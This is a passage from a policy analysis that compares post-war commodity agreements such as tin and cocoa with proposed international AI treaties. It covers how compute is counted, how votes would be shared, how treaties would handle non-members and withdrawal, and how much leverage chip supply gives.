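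All the post-war agreements ended, so there is no lasting success to compare with the failures. Their outcomes therefore can't show whether 60 percent, 90 percent or any other proposed minimum is correct.

Judging the agreements by how well they worked while they lasted gives more variation but still only six commodities. If three of the six had worked well and coverage made no difference, those three would still have the highest coverage by chance once in 20 times. The real cases are less tidy, and they aren't independent, because the recession of the early 1980s affected several markets at once and tin's collapse changed how governments saw the other agreements.

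Governments also chose which agreements to attempt. Participation thresholds made it harder for treaties with very low coverage to take effect, so there are few of them to study. The agreements that did take effect differed in their instruments and funding, and members sometimes changed the rules just as a country joined or left, as they did in cocoa in 1986.

Going back further adds cases but makes them harder to compare. The World Bank lists 22 non-oil schemes from before or during the Second World War, including company cartels and schemes Brazil ran alone. Some met their aims, such as the Bandoeng Pool, which had only two exporting members and sold off surplus tin between 1921 and 1925. Selling off a surplus is much easier than holding up a price for decades while outsiders expand.

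The minimum share would differ between commodities even with many more cases. Under the residual-demand formula, with the same demand elasticity of 0.3, members gain revenue from a small price rise only if they have more than 42 percent of sales when outsiders' supply elasticity is 0.2. The threshold rises to 65 percent when that elasticity is 1 and 77 percent when it is 2. The 65 percent figure matches the World Bank's average only by coincidence. Outsiders can usually expand output more over time, so members may need a larger share in an agreement's tenth year than in its first.

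The members' aim also matters, as the case of oil shows. OPEC's share of world oil production had fallen below 30 percent by 1983, lower than the tin council's share of tin production when the council collapsed, yet OPEC still exists. It had no common buffer stock to finance, and it stopped setting official prices in the mid-1980s. In 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped cutting its own output to support the market, and by April 1986 oil had fallen below $8 a barrel.

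## Who holds frontier compute, and what an agency without them would cover

A commodity council could measure its coverage in tonnes. An international AI agency that limited computing capacity would first have to decide which country to count that capacity under, because a company based in one country can own chips in a second and rent them to a customer in a third. The choice hardly changes how much coverage the agency would lose if the United States stayed out, but it greatly affects who would control the remaining votes.

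### What an agency would do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly strict version of such an agency. The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs) and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Member governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories made them, and give inspectors access to data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

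By a rough calculation, that limit is tight. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. If a training run gets half that rate from each chip, 16 chips need about a week to reach 10²² operations and almost two years to reach 10²⁴.

Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI. The draft does not weight votes by compute, even though it depends on counting chips. Compute-weighted votes are an idea borrowed from commodity agreements, and no AI body uses them.

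The argument for compute-weighted votes is much like Bilder's explanation of the coffee votes. The states with the most chips would give up the most under a limit, and they may refuse to join a body in which states with hardly any chips can outvote them. Weighting votes by compute might also encourage honesty, since a government would have to declare its chips to get votes for them.

The main objection is that the risks of AI affect people everywhere, but most of the votes would go to the governments with the most to lose from a strict limit. Governments might also build more capacity to gain votes, as sugar exporters raised their sales in 1976 and 1977 to get larger quotas.

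### Where the machines stand

The newest estimates by country are based on customs records and figures for domestic chip production. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

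Epoch AI put the American share for May 2025 at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Those figures measured the performance of known GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips that work together), so the lower Chinese figure in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean China's share fell.

Researchers can also estimate compute site by site, using satellite images and permits, but this captures less of the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database of 86 sites covered 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026. By the end of November, Epoch AI listed 99 sites. The table gives the five largest by compute and two in Asia.

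| Site | Country | Owner of the chips | Outside tenant in the site's name | Thousand H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceXAI | None | 1,475 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019 |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | Anthropic | 818 |
| Prometheus | United States | Meta | None | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | Microsoft | None | 769 |
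| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Unknown | None | 584 |
| Horinger | China | Huawei | None | 81 |

The location of the Malaysian site does not show who controls or uses its chips. Epoch AI estimates in *DayOne Nusajaya* that the site has about seven times as much compute as the one described in its *Huawei Horinger*, but does not know who owns the chips. If Malaysia joined an agency, a count by location would credit it with all 584,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia could inspect the building or cut off its power, but it could not necessarily give orders to the owner. The people using the chips might also be in another country, since customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely through cloud services (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

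### Who owns them and who rents them

American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* That is more than is located in all countries other than the United States and China combined. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

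The 71 percent is a minimum for American ownership because it leaves out smaller American owners. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used about 615,000 at the end of 2025 and owned most of them, which adds between 3 and 4 points. American companies therefore own at least about 75 percent. Much of the remaining 20 percent is harder to assign to a country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other" and does not break ownership down by where the chips are located.

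The ownership data also exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to Chinese companies' known chips raises China's share from 5 percent to about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent in the location figures. The low and high estimates give about 7 and 14 percent.

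China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership database but measures compute in electrical power, which puts China at around 11 percent. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt and Colossus 2 gets about 1,180. A treaty that counted megawatts, which inspectors can estimate from outside a building, would give China about twice as many votes as one that counted computing power.

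Ownership does not show who trains the models, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
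| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 36 percent of Stanford's world total, though the two counts may not refer to exactly the same date. The rest includes chips that run advertising systems, search features and other companies' software. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier labs. National shares of all AI compute are therefore only a rough guide to frontier compute, the capacity able to train or run the most capable models. All five of these developers belong to American companies, so counting compute by who uses it would probably give the United States an even larger share. But Epoch did not estimate Chinese developers' use in the same way, and Chinese companies can generally rent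 chips abroad without breaking American export controls.

### Coverage and votes with the United States or China outside

Suppose every country except the absentees joins an agency that divides 1,000 votes in proportion to compute, with no minimum and no cap. As in the tin and cocoa councils, the members share all the votes, no matter how much of the market the absentees hold.

The table uses Epoch's location figures and two ownership scenarios. The first assumes that American companies own the 75 percent already identified and nothing else. The second assumes they own 90 percent, as they would if most of the "Other" category were American. Both put China at 5 percent. The table lists votes for the United States, China, and all other countries, in that order.

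| | By location | By ownership, US at 75% | By ownership, US at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes if everyone joins | 720 / 100 / 180 | 750 / 50 / 200 | 900 / 50 / 50 |
| Coverage without the US | 28% | 25% | 10% |
| Votes without the US | – / 357 / 643 | – / 200 / 800 | – / 500 / 500 |
| Coverage without China | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Votes without China | 800 / – / 200 | 789 / – / 211 | 947 / – / 53 |
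| Coverage without either | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Votes without either | – / – / 1,000 | – / – / 1,000 | – / – / 1,000 |

Three results hold in every column. An agency without the United States would cover less than a third of the world's AI compute, far below the 52 percent of production that the tin council's members had in 1984. An agency without China would cover at least 90 percent. If the United States joined, it could pass or block any ordinary decision alone.

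Other governments probably wouldn't accept that last result. They could copy the tin treaty and cap each member at 450 votes. If votes were allocated by the location of compute, China would then have about 196 and the other members 354, enough together to outvote the United States. But a cap would remove much of the American government's reason to join. Like the commodity councils, an AI agency could instead require a second majority, in this case among states that hold little compute but use the models.

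After an American refusal, China's vote count would depend heavily on whether compute is counted by location or by ownership. It would have 357 votes by location and between 200 and 500 by ownership. Smuggled chips could change the count just as much. If American companies own 75 percent and the smuggled chips come out of the "other countries" share, China would have about 280 votes at Epoch's low estimate of smuggling and about 570, a majority, at the high one. To claim the votes from smuggled chips, China would have to admit that it had them.

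The choice matters most for an agency without either country. By location its members would have 18 percent of the world's AI compute, which might look like a useful start. But if American companies own 90 percent and only 72 percent stands in the United States, at least 18 percent must stand abroad. In that case American companies could own nearly everything in the members' data centres. (The location and ownership figures come from different dates and methods, so this is an illustration of the possible gap, not a measurement.)

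A member could still enforce rules on American-owned machines inside its borders. But a tenant that disliked the rules could send its work over the network to a data centre in Texas, whereas a Malaysian tin mine could not move its production abroad.

A single site could also give a country many votes. If the world total had doubled from 17.1 million H100-equivalents by October 2026, the Johor site would have had about 1.7 percent of it. In an agency without the United States and China, that site alone would give Malaysia more than 90 of the 1,000 votes, even though its chips may not belong to a Malaysian company.

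### Why 90 percent may not be enough

In the earlier residual-demand example, members with 90 percent of sales gained from raising the price. The share of compute an agency covers is harder to interpret. If the agency's purpose is to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, one outsider with enough chips can defeat that purpose, even without a large share of the world total.

Horinger is small by American standards, with well under 1 percent of the world's compute. At half their rated speed, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would need about three and a half hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in any training run. At that speed, the site would need about two weeks to reach 10²⁶, the level at which a California law begins to treat a model as a frontier model. Real training would probably take longer, since it is hard to keep so many chips busy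 at once. But even at a twentieth of the rated speed, the site would reach 10²⁶ in less than five months.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. An agency of every country except China would cover 90 percent of compute by location, while an agreement between only the United States and China would cover 82 percent. On these estimates, the agreement between the United States and China would delay the frontier longer despite covering less compute.

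Both estimates are guesses about how quickly rivals would catch up, made in 2025 by researchers who want a global halt. But the general argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Who is outside an AI agency, and how close they are to the frontier, matters more than it did in a commodity market. An agency with a more modest aim, such as collecting accident reports, could be useful with much lower coverage.

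Shares of compute can also change much faster than shares of tin production did, where Brazil took about nine years to go from a minor producer to the world's largest. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose total capacity grows at the same rate, and an outsider with 10 percent of it starts buying 20 percent of new capacity. If the total starts at 100 units, the outsider has 10. A year later the total is 250 units and the outsider has 40, or 16 percent. A count taken when a treaty took effect would be badly out of date before most commodity councils had held their first renewal talks.

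Forecasts differ on whether China will gain share in this way. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share, measured in power, will rise from about 11 to about 15 percent by 2031. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The forecasts are partly compatible, because China can also import chips, legally or not, and its own chips make up a larger share when compute is measured in power.

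### Joining the talks and accepting limits

The United States, whose absence would reduce an agency's coverage the most, has also been the most openly hostile to the idea. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A month earlier the UN General Assembly had set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, even though the panel assesses research and cannot issue rules.

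The policy analyst Anton Leicht concludes from American policy that international instruments cannot bind an American government that regards sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity (summarised in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). This fairly describes current policy, but it may be too strong as a prediction, since the American position on tin changed twice within a decade.

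The United States did sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy in 2024, under President Biden. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it does not limit compute. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it, but they did not include China or any other state from mainland East Asia, South-East Asia, South Asia or Africa.

China has been more willing to support new institutions. It backs the UN's work on AI, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal covered sharing technology, aligning standards and helping poorer countries use AI. It did not ask members to accept a limit on their chips, so a government could join and remain as free to train models as before. Even if every country except the United States joined, the organisation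 would cover at most 28 percent of AI compute, measured by where the compute is located.

In September 2026 the United States and China, which contain about 82 percent of the world's AI compute, announced a dialogue on AI. Scher and colleagues want to put the same two countries in charge of their proposed agreement. A dialogue can help each side explain what it is doing, and it might lead to something stricter, but it leaves both governments free to train whatever they like. The proposed council would restrict training and verify how each side used its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their plan did not exist in 2025.

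Most other governments have adopted few binding rules for the companies that build the most capable models. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have influence over how people use AI but no frontier company, which they defined as one that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere did not meet that threshold, based on estimated compute. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which ranged from risk assessment to incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the European Union none required developers to have their models evaluated.

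These states would have to run an agency if both the United States and China stayed out. They would hold all 1,000 votes, but they could not regulate the training of frontier models, because no company based in their territory trains one. They would have more influence over how people use such models in their own markets. Schwab and colleagues think these states could also build the systems that a future treaty would need, such as testing and incident reporting, though almost all the evaluation bodies they found lack the power to act on their results.

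## How AI treaty proposals deal with non-members

Commodity agreements did fairly little to the countries that stayed out. At most, members refused outsiders' tin or bought no more of their coffee than before. Several proposals for AI treaties go much further. Members would refuse to sell chips to non-members, keep their AI products out of the market or, under one draft, attack their data centres as a last resort. The proposals differ on whether a treaty could start without the United States and China.

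*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computing and negotiating the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. Later drafts give more detail on who has to join and what happens to countries that refuse or leave.

### A draft that starts with the United States and China

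The draft by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a veto each. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could overrule the agreement's technical staff. Training runs that require approval would need it in writing from both American and Chinese inspectors. Other members could join the council's discussions by invitation, but they could not vote, even on treaty amendments, unless the council admitted them.

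Those terms are hard on states other than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all of them, helped by offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctions if the offers fail. The draft has no article on entry into force and therefore no participation threshold, so the two founders could presumably start the agreement alone.

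Taiwan is a difficult case because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware, but China would not accept Taiwan as a state party. Scher and colleagues borrow a solution from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan does not belong to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

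An AI treaty would need a similar arrangement from the first day. Otherwise its rules would treat Taiwan as a non-member, and members would have to stop selling TSMC the machines it needs. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so Taiwan would be accepting limits on one of its main industries without a vote.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to any other non-member, and would need permission to sell it other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member countries, where inspectors would check what they ran, though Scher and colleagues mention that members could end this access too.

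Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, if a non-member seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would first use sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the country's AI projects, seize its chips or attack its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. But the target would have made no such promise and could retaliate, and attacking a nuclear-armed country could be too dangerous. This part of the draft is therefore most credible against weak non-members. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions, cyberattack and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, but acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the NPT and continuing its nuclear programme.

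A member could leave on 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. A tin member that did not renew, by contrast, got its share of the metal back. The AI rule protects the countries that stay, but it might discourage a government from joining if it is unsure it will want to stay. It would also be very hard to impose on the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger devices, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

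### The purpose of a limit, and leaving it

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a similar limit on training but a larger group of founders: the NATO countries and China. Some countries with a much smaller, but not negligible, ability to build frontier AI remain outside.

The founders might agree on a limit for different reasons. Finke's examples include worries about AI systems that act on their own, engineered pandemics, military instability and unemployment. Finke mainly asks when members should relax the limit, but members' reasons for having it also affect which countries need to join. A government worried about unemployment can do a good deal at home, whoever else joins. One worried about pandemics needs the cooperation of every country whose developers might release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. If the worry is a system nobody can control,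 every country able to build one has to accept the limit.

Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting a limit could be a global AI project under international monitoring. Finke warns that if the agreement can't end until a particular country takes part in such a project, that country gains considerable influence over how long the agreement lasts.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. As with the tin agreements, each renewal would give members a chance to leave. A further problem for an AI agreement is that developers who expected it to end could prepare for larger training runs before it expired.

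Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on how quickly an outsider might catch up. Suppose a country that is far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is around four months. A member that gave notice when construction began could therefore resume larger training runs at about the time the outsider's site opened. If the member had to give 12 months' notice, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the outsider would have a head start of about eight months. The departing member would also have given up its chips.

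Finke's short notice period lets members leave quickly if an outsider catches up, while the longer one protects the remaining members when a country leaves. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Capable outsiders can therefore weaken an agreement without training anything dangerous, because members will want a quick way out.

Arms control offers a precedent for a country leaving a treaty over threats from non-members. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had made with the Soviet Union. President George W. Bush said the treaty made it harder to defend against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which were parties to it.

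### Using trade to bring countries in

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed restricting what outsiders could sell as well as what they could buy. An International AI Organization would certify governments by checking whether their rules met a common standard, while national regulators would supervise companies. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

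Countries might have to pass these bans into law to be certified. The usual difficulty in enforcing a treaty is that each country would rather leave others to punish offenders. Trager and colleagues think this requirement would reverse that incentive, because a country that refused to penalise outsiders would lose its own certificate and face the same penalties.

AI is also harder to stop at a border than coffee. Customs officers could check a coffee certificate for the right stamps, but a programmer in an uncertified country can use AI to write some of the software in a car without leaving a visible trace. Members would have to choose between a ban on products sold directly as AI and a much broader one that could disrupt much of world trade. The proposal also excludes military and intelligence systems, so a certified government could still develop dangerous AI for its armed forces.

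Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start a regime and draw in other countries through their trade policies. The full report adds that the option of a smaller agreement may make a broad one easier to negotiate, presumably because a reluctant country could no longer block the others by refusing to join.

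So far, this has mostly led to more proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips. American export controls on chips already affect dozens of countries, but the United States imposes them as national policy, not as a penalty for staying out of a treaty.

### Who would have to join first

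Scher and colleagues have a good case for starting with the largest holders of compute. Only the United States and China can stop most frontier training by giving orders to companies on their territory. They also have the intelligence services to look for hidden data centres and the economic power to press other countries to join. Smaller countries would give up less by following them, since they were unlikely to lead in AI anyway. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported a similar plan, in which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown and all the major powers would make a deal.

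The drawback is that the world might have to wait indefinitely for both countries. Scher and colleagues sketch a way to start with smaller steps and leave limits for later. The two governments would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about data centres and warn each other before large training runs.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that smaller countries form an agreement without waiting for larger ones. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would just about qualify. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members. If a non-member's research became more dangerous, members would jointly increase the penalties, up to complete economic isolation.

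The tin and cocoa thresholds measured the trade that members would regulate. The middle-power threshold mainly measures how much economic pressure members could put on outsiders, so countries with hardly any frontier compute could meet it. This makes it easier to start early. Tin producers lost sales when they cut exports, but a country that trains no frontier models gives up little by promising not to train them. The growing coalition is meant to eventually give each superpower a reason to join, because joining would help it isolate the other.

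Commodity agreements only modestly support that hope. The United States belonged to only one of the six tin agreements, and the cocoa agreements operated for two decades without it. Either superpower could pressure the coalition's members one at a time or offer some of them a better deal for leaving. According to the plan itself, even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence.

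A coalition like this would probably do little direct harm if it failed, but limits on a country that leads in AI are riskier. Finke puts Chinese models around seven months behind American ones. If the United States stopped for six months and China kept going, the American lead would shrink to about a month. American developers would then have less time to test a dangerous system before a rival built one. Some researchers and investors might also move to the countries that refused to slow down, which could be the least cautious ones. Having no agreement could then be better than having one that restrained only careful developers.

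This argument assumes that developers would use their lead for safety work, which commercial pressure might prevent. It also assumes that the limits would start before the main rivals had joined. A treaty could avoid this by listing the countries that must accept the limits before the limits apply to anyone. For a safety agreement, such a list would probably work better than a threshold based on a percentage of world compute. The argument is much weaker against measures that hardly slow members down, such as tracking chips and reporting accidents.

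### When members buy fewer chips

A limit on compute could leak in the opposite way to a limit on tin or rubber exports. If members bought fewer chips, the price might fall and outsiders could buy more.

The following figures are invented to illustrate this. Chipmakers sell 100 units a year at a price of 1, with 80 going to members and 20 to outsiders. Members then limit their purchases to 60. Outsiders buy about 1 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price. If *k* is the elasticity of chip supply, the new price *p* satisfies

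100*p*<sup>*k*</sup> = 60 + 20/*p*

Leakage is the share of the members' 20-unit cut that outsiders buy instead.

| Elasticity of chip supply | New price | Outsiders' purchases | World purchases | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output stays the same) | 0.50 | 40 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 31.4 | 91.4 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 23.9 | 83.9 | 19% |

The first row is probably closest to the early months of a limit. Chip factories cost so much to build that their owners would rather accept a lower price than leave them idle. World purchases would then not fall, and outsiders' share would double from 20 to 40 percent. Over several years, chipmakers would build fewer factories and leakage would fall. If buyers were already waiting for chips, outsiders could take over members' cancelled orders without any drop in price.

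An export ban like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues would prevent this kind of leakage, apart from smuggling, if the chipmaking countries took part. Their draft also limits training but not purchases, so members could keep buying chips to run existing models. Leakage through prices is therefore mainly a danger for an agreement that restrains its members but lets chipmakers sell to anyone.

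Researchers can also move to countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money and chips to develop a frontier model. If he is roughly right, a country that recruited 30 of them would have at least a fifth of that group.

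The draft would have members keep track of where such researchers work. Paying them to stay might also help. Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work to make them less likely to help other countries build weapons.

People in member countries can buy from and invest in companies outside the agreement. If one of these companies offered a better model, they could use it over the internet unless their government blocked it. Import bans like those Trager and colleagues propose would reduce these sales. As with coffee, the bans would work best if members made up most of the market.

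### When one outsider is enough

These losses would weaken an AI agreement gradually, as Brazilian exports and smuggling weakened the tin agreement. But if the AI agreement is meant to keep anyone from building a system that nobody can control, one outside developer might defeat it, whereas no single shipment of tin could end the tin agreement.

Scher and colleagues compare an agreement on superintelligence with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries. That treaty has survived India, Pakistan and Israel staying out and North Korea leaving, but Scher and colleagues think an agreement on superintelligence could not survive even one failure.

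This affects how much recruiting each outsider helps. Suppose three capable countries are outside the treaty, and each has a 10 percent chance every year of building a system past the dangerous limit. If their chances are independent, the probability that none of them does so in five years is 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 21 percent. The next table shows how this probability changes as they join, assuming that members always comply.

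| Capable countries outside | Chance that none passes the limit in five years | Gain from recruiting one more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 14 points |
| 2 | 35% | 24 points |
| 1 | 59% | 41 points |
| 0 | 100% | |

Recruiting the last country to an AI agreement helps almost three times as much as recruiting the first. In the tin market, by contrast, removing 5,000 tonnes of outside exports would have reduced the council's purchases by about 5,000 tonnes, whether early or late. The last capable country outside an AI agreement could therefore demand very generous terms, better than those China or Russia could demand when they negotiated late entry into the tin and oil schemes.

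The difference from tin is smaller if the agreement has other aims. Experts disagree about how likely an advanced AI system is to cause irreversible harm. For more ordinary harms, such as fraud, an outsider adds to the damage gradually. An agreement may also be useful if it only delays a dangerous system, say by two years, before an outsider builds it. Members might have some warning, since a large data centre takes months to build and is visible in satellite images.

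### How long members could control chip supply

Brazil did not need the tin council's permission or supplies to mine more tin, and Malaysia could plant cocoa without help from the cocoa organisation. Countries that want to train frontier models, however, usually need chips from a few suppliers. In Scher and colleagues' account of the industry in 2025, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use.

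This gives members leverage over outsiders only if the supplying countries take part. A coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, where two of the main memory makers are based, could in principle deny supplies even to the United States. But the United States is home to Nvidia, and all three countries rely heavily on American military support.

An export ban would also leave outsiders with the chips they already had. Those chips would wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but smugglers, who already supply China, could replace some of them. An H100 is far easier to hide than five tonnes of tin, which cost as much in 1995 as an H100 did in 2025 (without adjusting for inflation).

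Better training methods could weaken members' control over AI even if no more chips reached non-members. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and just over 120 in four. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. In about four years, a non-member might therefore be able to train today's frontier models on clusters that are hard to detect.

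Scher and colleagues would ban research into better methods for this reason. Outsiders would not have agreed to the ban, but they might improve their methods more slowly if most of the best researchers lived in member countries and obeyed it.

A country that cannot buy chips has a stronger reason to make its own than American companies had to grow their own rubber in the 1920s. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. China would probably need less time because it already has a chip industry. But it still depends partly on foreign memory chips, so cutting off supplies could constrain it for several years. Countries with no chip industry would be easier to keep from the frontier of AI, but they were less likely to reach it anyway.
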